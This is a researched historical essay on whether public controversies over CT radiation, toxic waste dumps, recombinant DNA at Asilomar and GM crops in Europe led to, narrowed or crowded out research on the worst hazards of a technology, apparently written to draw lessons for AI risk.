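Best found more competition between medical research and other federal spending, with medical research winning out over programmes that were more redistributive or more controversial. Still, according to the publisher's summary of Best's *Common Enemies*, the book that includes this chapter, efforts to solve other problems were not crowded out overall. People who relied on the programmes that lost out might disagree.

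The campaigns also changed the arguments officials used to divide the money. According to the sociology website The Society Pages, the campaigns persuaded policymakers to see research funding as a benefit to patients rather than researchers. It then made sense to compare how much each group of patients received. AIDS research received far more money than research on any other disease, so nearly every other group could show that its disease was underfunded in "dollars per death", as Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding* describes. Congress liked the measure because it was simple and seemed fair. But sympathy for the victims evidently still affected funding, because lung and liver cancer, which people often blame on smoking and drinking, received smaller increases than Best's model predicted.

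This kind of redirection is a particular problem for work on catastrophes. A disaster that has not happened yet has killed nobody, so any spending on it looks extravagant when measured in dollars per death. A backlash that made officials count present victims could therefore hurt catastrophe research even while the total budget grew. Grant applications for this research would score badly, so it could lose funding without anyone deciding to move the money elsewhere.

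### Overdoses and waste dumps

Public alarm can also lead companies to spend more on safety. In late 2009, American newspapers and broadcasters reported that CT scanners, which use X-rays, had given some patients large overdoses of radiation. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) compared patents and regulatory clearances for radiation devices before and after the scandal, using other medical technologies as a control. Manufacturers developed more technology to reduce radiation risk and released more new products.

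This is good evidence that fear can change the direction of research, because the comparison with other technologies helps to rule out a general boom in medical invention. It is poor evidence that concern about a side issue spills over into research on other harms, because the companies worked on the same harm that patients feared, radiation. They also had a market, since hospitals could reassure patients by buying safer scanners. If residents object to the noise of a data centre, their complaints give its owner a similar reason to buy quieter fans, but no reason to study whether the AI models inside could escape human control.

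The US Environmental Protection Agency's review of its own priorities, *Unfinished Business* (1987), is the best source on a case where public fear and expert estimates differed. About 75 of the agency's managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems by how much cancer, other illness, ecological damage and economic or similar harm each was causing, then compared the rankings with the agency's efforts and with opinion polls. The agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the experts' estimates of risk. Hazardous waste sites worried the public a great deal and got a lot of effort, though the experts rated their risk medium or low. Indoor radon, the thinning of the ozone layer and global warming ranked high for risk but got little effort.

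There were legitimate reasons for part of the mismatch. The experts ranked the risk that remained with existing controls in place, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already dealing with it. The agency also had to carry out the laws Congress had passed, and it had limited authority over the air inside people's homes. The comparison also doesn't show that spending on waste dumps took money away from protecting the ozone layer. Congress had paid for much of the clean-up of abandoned sites with special taxes on oil and chemicals, which it might never have collected without the public's anger about toxic waste. The United States still signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, in September of the same year, even though the issue was a low priority at the agency.

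Still, *Unfinished Business* shows how limited attention can limit research. The public noticed waste dumps, Congress wrote laws about them, and the agency's staff then worked on what the laws required. This could happen without anyone becoming less worried about global warming.

The evidence for crowding out is therefore strongest for public and political attention, though the direct evidence comes more from tweets and news coverage than from legislatures. Whether causes crowd each other out of funding depends on the budget. When it is growing, a campaign for one cause can succeed without hurting the others. The danger is greatest when the budget is flat or when officials adopt a measure that gives no weight to harms that have not yet happened. The case that people have a fixed amount of worry is weak, although no published estimate yet shows how stories about AI's present harms affect people's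 fear of a catastrophe.

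## Did the recombinant DNA controversy lead to research on the worst hazards?

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one species to another, and some of them soon asked their colleagues to stop. Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different sources. A common method starts with a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium carries in addition to its main chromosome. A biologist cuts the loop open with an enzyme, joins it to a piece of DNA from another organism, such as a fly or a frog, and puts it back into a bacterium. When the bacterium divides, each new cell has a copy of the foreign DNA. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, puts the foreign DNA at less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own.

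The first people to object were scientists who feared a catastrophe, such as a new disease or an epidemic of cancer. The controversy is therefore weak evidence about protests over side issues. It is better evidence about how a controversy may lead researchers to study one of a technology's possible catastrophes and ignore another.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to copy the virus's genes by putting them into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), the bacterium that most laboratories used. She described the plan at a summer course in June 1971. The instructor, Robert Pollack, was horrified and telephoned Berg. Pollack feared that the experiment could copy a cancer-causing gene and spread it through the human population (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar,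 Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

Pollack feared that a worker who swallowed a few of the altered bacteria might carry a growing supply of tumour genes and pass them on. Nobody knew whether this would happen, but SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, *E. coli* lives in the human intestine, and bacteria multiply and pass DNA to one another. Mertz gave up the project, and Berg, who at first saw no danger, postponed that part of the work.

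Some evidence about SV40 was already reassuring. Manufacturers had grown early polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells, and some batches contained the live virus. In January 1973 Berg organised a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, where scientists reviewed what they knew about several million people who had received the vaccine. They found no sign of a change in cancer rates, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the NIH's director from 1975 to 1981. But the vaccine had exposed people to the virus, not to a gut bacterium that kept copying the virus's genes.

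Participants at the 1973 meeting also argued about money. Francis Black of Yale said the cost of safety would reduce the number of research grants, and that five or ten deaths might be a small loss if cancer could be controlled. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, could not accept the deaths so easily, and wanted the National Cancer Institute either to pay for safety or to declare the viruses harmless. Cancer researchers saw safety spending as a threat to their grants well before the public took any interest.

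### From a voluntary pause to a public fight

By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had made gene splicing much easier, and the worry spread beyond one experiment. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, calling for a moratorium on two kinds of work. They asked scientists everywhere not to give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and not to join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. They acknowledged acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and asked the NIH to set up a committee that would oversee experiments on the hazards. Scientists therefore requested hazard research about two years before the public conflict began.

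About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Nearly all were molecular biologists, and few had worked with dangerous germs. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. The panel members sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience.

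The moratorium had also made the hazards harder to measure. Fredrickson points out that the experiments scientists had given up as too dangerous were the ones that could have measured the risk. Participants had to imagine possible disasters and argue about how likely each one was.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained what might happen if something went wrong. One of them, Roger Dworkin, described negligence lawsuits and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to "close ranks" and show that they could finish the job themselves. They had some reason to worry, since the year before, the federal government had barred funding for all research on fetuses. The next morning the scientists agreed, with four or five people opposed, that most experiments could resume under safeguards.

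The NIH turned the agreement into detailed guidelines, which it issued in the summer of 1976. These banned some experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment:

- P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for certain steps.
- P3 required air to flow inwards through the whole laboratory.
- P4 required airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through built-in gloves.

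Many experiments also required weakened bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that at one level, no more than about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory.

The argument took place mostly among scientists until the summer of 1976, when it became a public conflict in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. The city council held heated hearings and called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It then appointed a review board of seven people who knew nothing about recombinant DNA when they started, including a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil.

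After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. It also urged the federal government to pay for studies of whether the bacteria could survive in laboratory workers' intestines. This is the clearest case in the controversy of public pressure producing a demand for hazard research, and the people who made the demand had no scientific careers at stake.

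Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses testified. One aim was to extend the guidelines to private companies. The sponsors disagreed about the details, and none of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Some local and state governments did pass laws, including Berkeley, Princeton, Maryland and New York State.

The critics were concerned about more than accidents. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, had sent Asilomar an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Its signers doubted that molecular biologists could regulate themselves wisely. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, as saying that most participants read the letter and threw it away.

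An earlier attempt at self-regulation had given the critics a good argument. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, did not want to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients promised to take precautions. The NIH later adopted this policy and had outside researchers sign an agreement. According to Fredrickson, a number of them broke it.

### Testing the feared accident

Some of the most useful hazard research predates the fight in Cambridge. Most laboratories used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had been grown in labs since the 1920s and seemed poorly suited to life in the gut. Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had volunteers swallow K-12 to study how well it survived and whether it passed plasmids to bacteria already in the gut. They told the Asilomar participants that the risk of such transfers was low.

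In June 1977, infectious disease specialists discussed K-12 at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. According to Talbot, who worked at the NIH, they agreed that the strain was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Part of the argument came from general microbiology. *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, an essay published in The Harvard Crimson that February, points out that very few species of bacteria can cause disease. A dangerous one has to survive in the body, resist its defences, do damage and spread to someone else. A weak laboratory strain would need to gain all these abilities together, and one extra gene is unlikely to supply them.

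This is a strong argument against an accidental epidemic of K-12, but scientists had raised other hazards. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, lists eleven under discussion by 1973. One was that DNA for an animal protein, copied in *E. coli*, could get into a person and provoke the immune system to attack both it and the person's natural *E. coli*. That could seriously weaken a laboratory worker without causing an epidemic. K-12 might also pass its new gene to a hardier gut bacterium before dying. The British experiments suggested this would be rare, but the Falmouth argument about K-12's weakness does not rule it out.

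In the best-known experiments, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH tested a risk close to the one Pollack had first feared. They worked with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents but is not known to harm people. It infects mice so easily that even a small leak of working virus from the bacteria should show up.

Before adding any bacteria, they needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, injected the DNA into mice and found it 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting them than whole virus particles. Still, a thousandth of a microgram or less of injected DNA was typically enough to infect a mouse. Mice that swallowed microgram amounts, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

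The researchers then put the complete polyoma DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice, some by mouth and some by injection. They checked the animals' blood for antibodies, which would reveal an infection. When the bacteria carried a single copy of the viral DNA on a plasmid, the mice did not become infected.

The results were more mixed when the team used a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to carry the DNA. A single copy was again harmless, but phage carrying two copies joined end to end infected some mice when injected, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. This is probably because splicing cuts open polyoma's circular DNA, which interrupts a single copy. Two copies in a row contain one complete, uninterrupted set of genes, which a mouse cell can sometimes cut out and use to make virus.

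These experiments were good evidence that putting a tumour virus's DNA into weakened bacteria was safer than working with the virus itself, which laboratories already did. They could not show that every recombinant DNA experiment was safe, because the team had tested only one virus, in mice, using weakened laboratory bacteria, and had not tested genes for toxins or hormones.

Looking for infection also misses one kind of danger, because a fragment of a virus that cannot produce new virus may still cause cancer. In *A cloned polyoma DNA fragment representing the 5' half of the early gene region*, Light, Chowdhury and colleagues (1980) reported that one such fragment could cause tumours. This did not show that bacteria in the gut could deliver the fragment to an animal's cells, but it did mean that the absence of polyoma antibodies in a mouse was not proof that the DNA was harmless.

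The NIH's formal programme of risk assessment came late. Berg and colleagues had asked for experiments on the hazards in a letter in July 1974. The NIH proposed a plan in April 1979 and adopted it that September, more than five years after the letter. It held a workshop in 1980 and was still proposing updates to the plan in December 1982, several years after the height of the public conflict.

### How the rules loosened

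By then the NIH had already begun to relax its guidelines. The December 1978 revision generally lowered containment requirements and exempted the experiments with the least potential for harm. Officials had sent a 136-page draft to more than 2,500 people, and 170 responded. The NIH then changed the guidelines about every three months, exempting more experiments and requiring approval for fewer. By 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015).

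The same revision gave outsiders more influence. The NIH's advisory committee had started with 14 members, all scientists, and had since added two laymen. The revision expanded it to 25, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each institution's biosafety committee also needed at least two outside members to represent the surrounding community. The public conflict probably helped create these seats. The seats lasted, but members of a committee that approves experiments do not necessarily start research on hazards that nobody has proposed to study.

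Companies remained free to ignore the guidelines, although from 1980 the NIH let them register their experiments voluntarily. Commercial interest had been growing for years. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing that covered work by Boyer and Cohen, who had both signed the moratorium letter. Boyer helped to found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi describes an intense race to clone the gene for insulin, in which a team at the University of California, San Francisco broke the safety rules. By the late 1970s, complaints that regulation and patents were harming science had begun to overshadow worries about safety.

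### The subject Asilomar left out

From the start, biologists worried about catastrophic misuse as well as accidents. Shortly before the Asilomar conference, the panel on plasmids wrote that military use might be the greatest hazard. Its members included Richard Novick, a microbiologist who campaigned against biological weapons. The panel wanted the conference to call for a treaty banning the construction of genetically altered microbes for any military purpose.

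In the opening speech, David Baltimore, another of the organisers, called gene splicing "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. The draft that participants voted on omitted the panel's statement. Susan Wright, a historian of science, listened to the tapes of the final session. Drawing on Wright's work, Cobb reports that some participants repeatedly tried to add a sentence saying that certain experiments were too dangerous for anyone to do, and that Berg and Baltimore resisted. Berg eventually offered a milder version, saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment "available today". This left open the possibility of doing them later and did not mention weapons.

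Cobb notes that before the Asilomar conference met, the Soviet Union had already started a secret programme called FERMENT, which used recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. Five Soviet scientists attended the conference, and their spokesman supported the consensus. The Soviet Union was also a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons and came into effect a month after the conference. The US National Academies recount that in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had kept up a large clandestine programme despite the treaty.

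The organisers may have had several reasons for avoiding the subject of weapons. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) reports that they expected it to cause an alarmist overreaction, and used the treaty as a pretext. Baltimore later said the scientists had believed, "somewhat naively", that everyone would obey the treaty (quoted in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*, Jacobsen, 2026). At the time, he said the panel's statement had been dropped because participants were split, and some thought a permanent ban on any experiment would violate the freedom of inquiry.

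These explanations are compatible, and the treaty probably did reassure people. Peterson notes that fear of biological weapons had been fading in the early 1970s as the Americans and Soviets negotiated. But the treaty had no inspection system. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon the American weapons programme, could have explained this weakness to the conference, but he was not there. Cobb found no sign in Berg's or Meselson's papers that anyone had considered inviting him.

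People also disagree about how much the omission mattered. Grace argues that recombinant DNA does not seem to have made biological warfare much more dangerous, and cites Baltimore's later opinion that natural germs still make better weapons than artificial ones. Cobb writes that the Soviet Union successfully applied the technique to weapons. Even if Grace is right, nobody could have known that in 1975, when the man who took weapons off the agenda thought the technology might be the most potent one available.

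A few more hours discussing weapons at Asilomar would not have stopped a secret Soviet programme, but they might more realistically have changed what American scientists and officials did next. The guidelines, the Falmouth workshop and the polyoma experiments all concerned accidents. Serious work on weapons would have required different research, such as how to detect a hidden programme or defend against an altered germ. The question of weapons went to diplomats instead, and in 1980 the treaty's members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA, though they still had no way to check that everyone complied.

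### Who narrowed the question?

Public pressure is unlikely to explain the exclusion of weapons, because Baltimore ruled the subject out in February 1975, more than a year before the fight in Cambridge began. The organisers may have chosen to leave it out because they expected a backlash. A similar fear later narrowed the questions that officials asked about nanotechnology.

The wish to avoid regulation is a better explanation, though it fits some decisions more closely than others. It explains why the scientists were so determined to leave Asilomar with an agreement, which a dispute about weapons or human genetic engineering could easily have prevented. The choice of participants also made agreement easier. Sheldon Krimsky, another historian of the controversy, suggested that the organisers could have sought help from experts on infectious disease, environmental groups and workers' health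 organisations, but admitted that they would then have risked losing control of the issues.

When the public became involved, it mostly did not widen the debate to include weapons. Whatever else worried them, the residents of Cambridge had a practical reason to concentrate on containment, because a city council can close a local laboratory but has no power over a foreign army. Both the scientists and the politicians who wanted to regulate them ended up arguing about how a microbe might escape by accident.

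The consensus that such accidents were unlikely is also in dispute. Fredrickson's history and the National Library of Medicine's account of Berg's career both attribute it mainly to evidence. In both accounts, scientists were cautious when they knew little and relaxed the rules as they learned more. The Library also reports Berg's later view that the technology may owe much of its success to this early caution.

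Wright's *Molecular Politics* offers a more political explanation, based on archives, government records and interviews in the United States and Britain. Wright argues that the experts at Falmouth agreed on a narrow point, that K-12 was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Leading biologists and officials then treated this as if it settled the hazards in general, while they were trying to fend off legislation and companies wanted to use the technique. If this account is correct, the public got a more reassuring message than the evidence supported, even though the experts may have been right about everything they agreed on.

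The order of events gives Wright some support. The NIH's advisory committee began drafting its revisions in the spring of 1977, before the Falmouth workshop. The polyoma results came out in 1979, after the first major relaxation, although officials may have seen them earlier. The formal plan for risk assessment came later still. If evidence alone had driven the process, more of the research should have come first. The two fullest accounts of how the evidence reassured everyone also come from NIH officials describing their own agency's decisions.

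But Fredrickson's side has good evidence too. The British tests of K-12 were available in 1975. The NIH also held separate meetings on viruses and on plant diseases before it issued the 1978 revision, so officials did not rely only on Falmouth. By 1983, when Talbot was writing, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms without any demonstrated harm. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) concludes that the fears expressed at Asilomar were "greatly overstated". Fredrickson himself argues that nobody should use this later record to judge the decisions of 1975, because the people who made them could not have known it.

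Most likely, the evidence was good on the question scientists asked, but politics influenced which question they asked and how soon they felt able to stop. The controversy did lead to research on a possible catastrophe, and the answer was reassuring and probably correct. But scientists had requested that research before the public fight, so the backlash added at most urgency, money or scrutiny. Neither the scientists nor their critics produced a comparable programme on deliberate misuse, which some participants had considered the greatest danger.

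Biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. By then, disputes over dangerous pathogens had also led to moratoria. This time the organisers included biological weapons in the programme, pairing them with pathogen research as one of five themes. The other themes included the use of AI in biotechnology, the construction of synthetic cells, and engineered organisms intended for release outside the laboratory.

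## What did opposition to genetically modified crops do to safety research?

Genetically modified (GM) crops took recombinant DNA from the laboratory into fields and food. Most GM crops grown in the 1990s carried a gene from another species that let them survive a particular weedkiller or make Bt, a protein that kills certain insects. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and few American shoppers noticed. In Europe, protests have kept the same crops off nearly all farms ever since.

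The biologists who argued over gene splicing in the 1970s feared an epidemic, but the Europeans who later fought GM crops mostly had other concerns.

### Why Europeans objected

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe. American GM soybeans reached European ports later that year, and officials again told shoppers not to worry. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The BSE crisis and Dolly made official assurances about biology and food harder to believe, though neither involved GM crops. Charlie Harrison, who studied the protests for lessons about AI, reports that opposition to GM crops rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33%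 to 51% in Britain.

The soybeans also caused a dispute about choice. American exporters mixed GM beans with ordinary ones, and soya goes into many processed foods, so shoppers could not avoid GM ingredients. Monsanto, the American company that developed the beans, also sold the weedkiller they were engineered to survive, and it barred farmers by contract from saving seed for the next year. Protesters called the company "Monsatan". In France, opposition to GM crops merged with a defence of local food. José Bové, a sheep farmer who had helped destroy GM maize seed in 1998, became famous the next year for dismantling a half-built McDonald's.

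People also feared that GM crops would harm health and the environment. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. Conservationists worried about farmland birds and about genes spreading to wild plants. But most Europeans did not reject genetic engineering as such. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) cites a 2002 survey in which people who disliked GM plants strongly supported medical uses of biotechnology. Insulin made by altered bacteria has an obvious benefit for diabetics, while shoppers gained almost nothing from soybeans that were easier to weed.

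### Six years without approvals

From October 1998 the European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops for sale. This halt is called a de facto moratorium because no law ordered it. Approvals needed the support of a large majority of national governments, so a few could block them. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would suspend approvals until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and tracing. Germany and Belgium joined them later. In October 2001, before the labelling rules were ready, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposed restarting approvals. CORDIS's *Commission presents GMO research projects* reports that several governments refused. The halt lasted until May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn.

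The moratorium covered sales of GM crops, but scientists could still apply to grow them in experiments. In principle, Europe could have blocked sales while continuing to study the crops' hazards.

### More grants and fewer field trials

Public spending on safety research grew. The European Commission contributed about €70 million to 81 projects between 1985 and 2000, according to CORDIS, the EU's research news service. The Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) describes another 50 projects, worth about €200 million, from 2001 to 2010. Over the same period, companies and universities applied to run far fewer field trials, according to annual figures in Nature Biotechnology's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*.

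| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| EU grants for GM safety research | about €70 million, 1985–2000 | about €200 million, 2001–2010 |
| Average per year | about €4 million | about €20 million |
| Notifications of GM field trials | 254 in 1998 | 61 in 2001, an estimated 33 in 2002 |

The increase in grants somewhat overstates the gain for safety research. The EU's whole research budget was growing quickly, so part of the money would probably have come anyway. The figures also are not adjusted for inflation and exclude national programmes. The Commission had been paying for this research since 1982, long before most Europeans had heard of GM crops. It puts its total spending since then at over €300 million, although the two collections of projects add up to only €270 million.

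Some of the later money also went to projects that few people would call safety research. Nine of the 50 projects were about new products, such as poplar trees for fuel and alternative sources of rubber, or the breeding methods behind them. Another six were about communication or public opinion, including one on whether European consumers buy GM food. The rest covered many of the protesters' complaints. Scientists studied whether Bt crops harm pollinators, whether genes escape from cultivated lettuce and chicory into their wild relatives, and whether genes from GM food can pass to bacteria in the human gut. The Commission acknowledges that it launched many of the projects to address public concerns as well as scientific unknowns.

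The Commission concluded from this work that GM organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. Officials had hoped that such findings would end the argument. In October 2001 the research commissioner, Philippe Busquin, wanted the public to hear more about 15 years of studies that had found no significant danger, to calm "irrational fears" (CORDIS's *EU round table dialogue aims to bridge GMO debate extremes*). The governments blocking approvals continued to do so for another two and a half years.

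The fall in European field trials is harder to explain away. Trial notifications did not collapse in the United States, which had between 900 and 1,100 a year. An American trial needs a new notification every year, while one European notification covers 2.6 years on average. But even multiplying the 61 European notifications from 2001 by 2.6 gives only about 160.

Companies had less reason to test crops they could not sell. Two-thirds of large firms in the industry cancelled at least one GM project, blaming the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. Large multinationals ran 65% of European trials, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, so their withdrawal explains much of the drop in trials.

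Activists also attacked the trials directly. Some destroyed fields at night without seeking publicity, which made experiments more expensive and discouraged new ones. Harrison notes that extra security for one British trial of GM wheat cost £180,000. In October 2001 the High Court in London ruled that public order laws did not apply to people who destroyed GM crops in an empty field. A Commission review found that fear of "malicious destruction" was still discouraging trials in 2004 (Environment Daily, *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research*, 2004).

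When Europe lost field trials, it also lost some safety research. A field trial shows whether a new gene stays stable outdoors and how the plant affects its surroundings, and regulators rely heavily on the results. But most trials were steps towards a product. Lheureux and Menrad classed 77% of the traits under test as agronomic, such as tolerance of weedkillers or resistance to insects. If a company abandons a crop, nobody needs to know how safe it would have been. The important loss was knowledge that would have applied to other crops, and there is no good estimate of how much the missing trials would have produced.

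Scientists who reported hazards also faced pressure, often from people who supported the technology. Delborne (2005), in *Pathways of Scientific Dissent in Agricultural Biotechnology*, follows three cases. Pusztai's institute suspended him and stopped him from speaking about his work. The University of California, Berkeley, at first denied tenure to Ignacio Chapela, who had reported finding modified DNA in traditional Mexican maize. John Losey of Cornell University found that pollen from Bt maize could kill monarch caterpillars, and critics attacked both his methods and the importance of the result. Some of the scientific criticism was deserved, since Pusztai's and Chapela's experiments had real weaknesses. The most useful follow-up came in Losey's case, when American and Canadian scientists measured how much pollen caterpillars encounter in the field and reported in 2001 that the risk to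 monarch populations was negligible.

### Britain's farm trials

The most ambitious research from the European dispute took place on British farms. By 1998 several GM crops had passed most of the regulatory hurdles for commercial growing in Britain. These crops tolerated powerful weedkillers, so farmers could spray them after the crop had come up. Firbank and colleagues (2003), in *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, describe the worry that the weedkillers might work too well and remove the wild plants that support farmland birds. Under heavy political pressure, the government agreed a programme of large trials with SCIMAC, an industry group. *The field-scale evaluation of herbicide-tolerant genetically modified crops conducted in the UK* describes how a consortium of scientists ran the trials under an independent scientific committee.

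The trials, known as the Farm Scale Evaluations, ran from 1999 to 2003 and covered beet, maize, and spring-sown and autumn-sown oilseed rape. Researchers planted half of each field with the GM crop and half with a conventional variety, so that both halves had the same farmer and much the same soil and weather. They used 60 to 70 sites for each crop, spread over three starting years from 2000 (Squire, Brooks and colleagues (2003), *On the rationale and interpretation of the Farm Scale Evaluations*), and counted weeds, seeds and insects. The ecological work cost the public about £5.4 million over five years (Hansard (2002)), and SCIMAC supplied the crops.

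The results came out in October 2003 and gave neither side what it wanted. Walgate's *Mixed results in GM crop trial* reports less wildlife in and around GM beet and oilseed rape than in the conventional halves of the fields, but more with GM maize. The difference came from the weedkillers. Farmers growing conventional maize often used atrazine, which was so effective that switching to the GM crop and its weedkiller left more weeds alive.

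The use of atrazine also left the maize trial open to criticism, because the EU was about to ban the weedkiller. A committee of MPs called the trial "unsatisfactory, indeed invalid" for this reason (e-politix's *MPs warn against 'irresponsible' GM decision* (2004)). The researchers looked again at the results from fields where farmers had used other weedkillers, and found that GM maize still had an advantage, though a smaller one. In March 2004 the government rejected the beet and rape and approved the maize with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic.

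Without the dispute, these trials would probably not have happened on anything like this scale. American farmers were already growing millions of hectares of similar crops, and their government had commissioned nothing comparable. But protesters also disrupted the trials. In July 1999, Greenpeace activists cut down part of a trial field of GM maize, and a jury later acquitted them.

The trials also addressed a narrower question than the public was asking. They measured how different ways of killing weeds affect farmland wildlife, which mattered in a country that had lost many of its farmland birds. They did not test whether GM food was safe to eat or address concerns about corporate power.

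### Rats, tumours and a retracted paper

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a biologist at the University of Caen in France, published a two-year experiment on rats given a Monsanto maize called NK603, the weedkiller Roundup, or both. He reported more tumours and earlier deaths than in the control group, and newspapers printed his photographs of rats with large growths.

Most toxicologists and the EU's food safety authority thought the experiment could not support these conclusions. Séralini had divided 200 rats into groups of ten, so only ten males and ten females served as controls. The strain he used often develops tumours in old age whatever it eats. With groups this small, a few extra tumours in one of them could easily be due to chance. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor had found no sign of fraud but called the results inconclusive. Another journal republished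 the paper in 2014.

By then the Commission had set aside €3 million for a proper two-year study of the same maize. The project, G-TwYST, used 50 rats of each sex per group to test for cancer, and found no harm from NK603, with or without Roundup. A separate French project fed rats GM maize for six months and also found no meaningful effect.

Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, counted six large EU projects on GM plants in this period, which received about €20 million of public money in total. Only part of that money went toward answering Séralini, because one of the six, GRACE, began before his paper came out, and others studied different subjects. Testbiotech also objected that five of the six coordinators had strong ties to institutions affiliated with the biotech industry. People who distrusted the industry could therefore dismiss the reassuring results as well.

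A frightening claim about a food that millions of people eat is worth checking if the check is cheap, and €3 million is little compared with what the EU spends on research. But experts had expected the result, and it was useful only to people willing to accept it. The scientists who ran the large feeding studies recommended against making such tests routine, arguing that feeding whole maize to rats reveals little unless something about the plant already suggests a particular harm. EU rules from 2013 nevertheless require a 90-day rat study for most new GM crops, so laboratories may go on doing these tests for decades because of what people feared in 2012.

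### The seed that would not grow

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and a cotton seed company, Delta and Pine Land, received a patent on a way to make a crop's seeds sterile. An activist group called the method "terminator". The plant carries a gene for a toxin that kills seeds late in their development, but a stretch of DNA keeps this gene switched off. Before selling the seed, the company soaks it in a chemical that activates a second gene, whose product cuts out the blocking DNA. The farmer's crop then yields a full harvest, but the harvested seeds make the toxin and cannot sprout.

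The inventors' main purpose was commercial, since farmers would have to buy new seed every year. Many farmers in poor countries plant seed they have saved, and the prospect of a company preventing this caused outrage around the world. In October 1999 Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised not to sell sterile seeds. The following year the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, recommended against even field-testing them. No company has put the technology on the market.

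Yet sterility might have helped with one of the protesters' complaints, the spread of modified genes. If neither spilled GM seeds nor the offspring of GM plants and wild relatives can grow, the new gene should die out quickly. This episode is the closest the GM dispute came to a backlash destroying a safety technology.

There are good reasons to doubt that the sterile-seed switch would have worked well. It would not have stopped pollen from carrying the genes to a neighbour's plants, and some of the neighbour's saved seed would then fail to grow, which would be a new harm. The switch would also have to work almost every time. Oilseed rape can drop more than ten million seeds per hectare at harvest, so a switch that worked in 99% of them would still leave over 100,000 able to sprout. Only these seeds would breed, so any fault that disabled the sterilising toxin would tend to spread.

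The protests probably caused a modest loss to research on containment. An imperfect barrier might still have been useful alongside others, and the ban on field tests made it hard to find out. But containment research continued, and campaigners attacked some of that too. The Commission's list for 2001 to 2010 includes one of their targets, TRANSCONTAINER, a project to develop "efficient and stable biological containment systems" for GM plants.

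### Was there a catastrophe to study?

None of this research focused mainly on catastrophic risks. The Farm Scale Evaluations dealt with weeds and wildlife, and the rat studies tested whether one kind of maize was slowly poisonous. Judging by their titles, none of the Commission's 50 projects concerned a disaster on the scale of a pandemic or a reactor meltdown.

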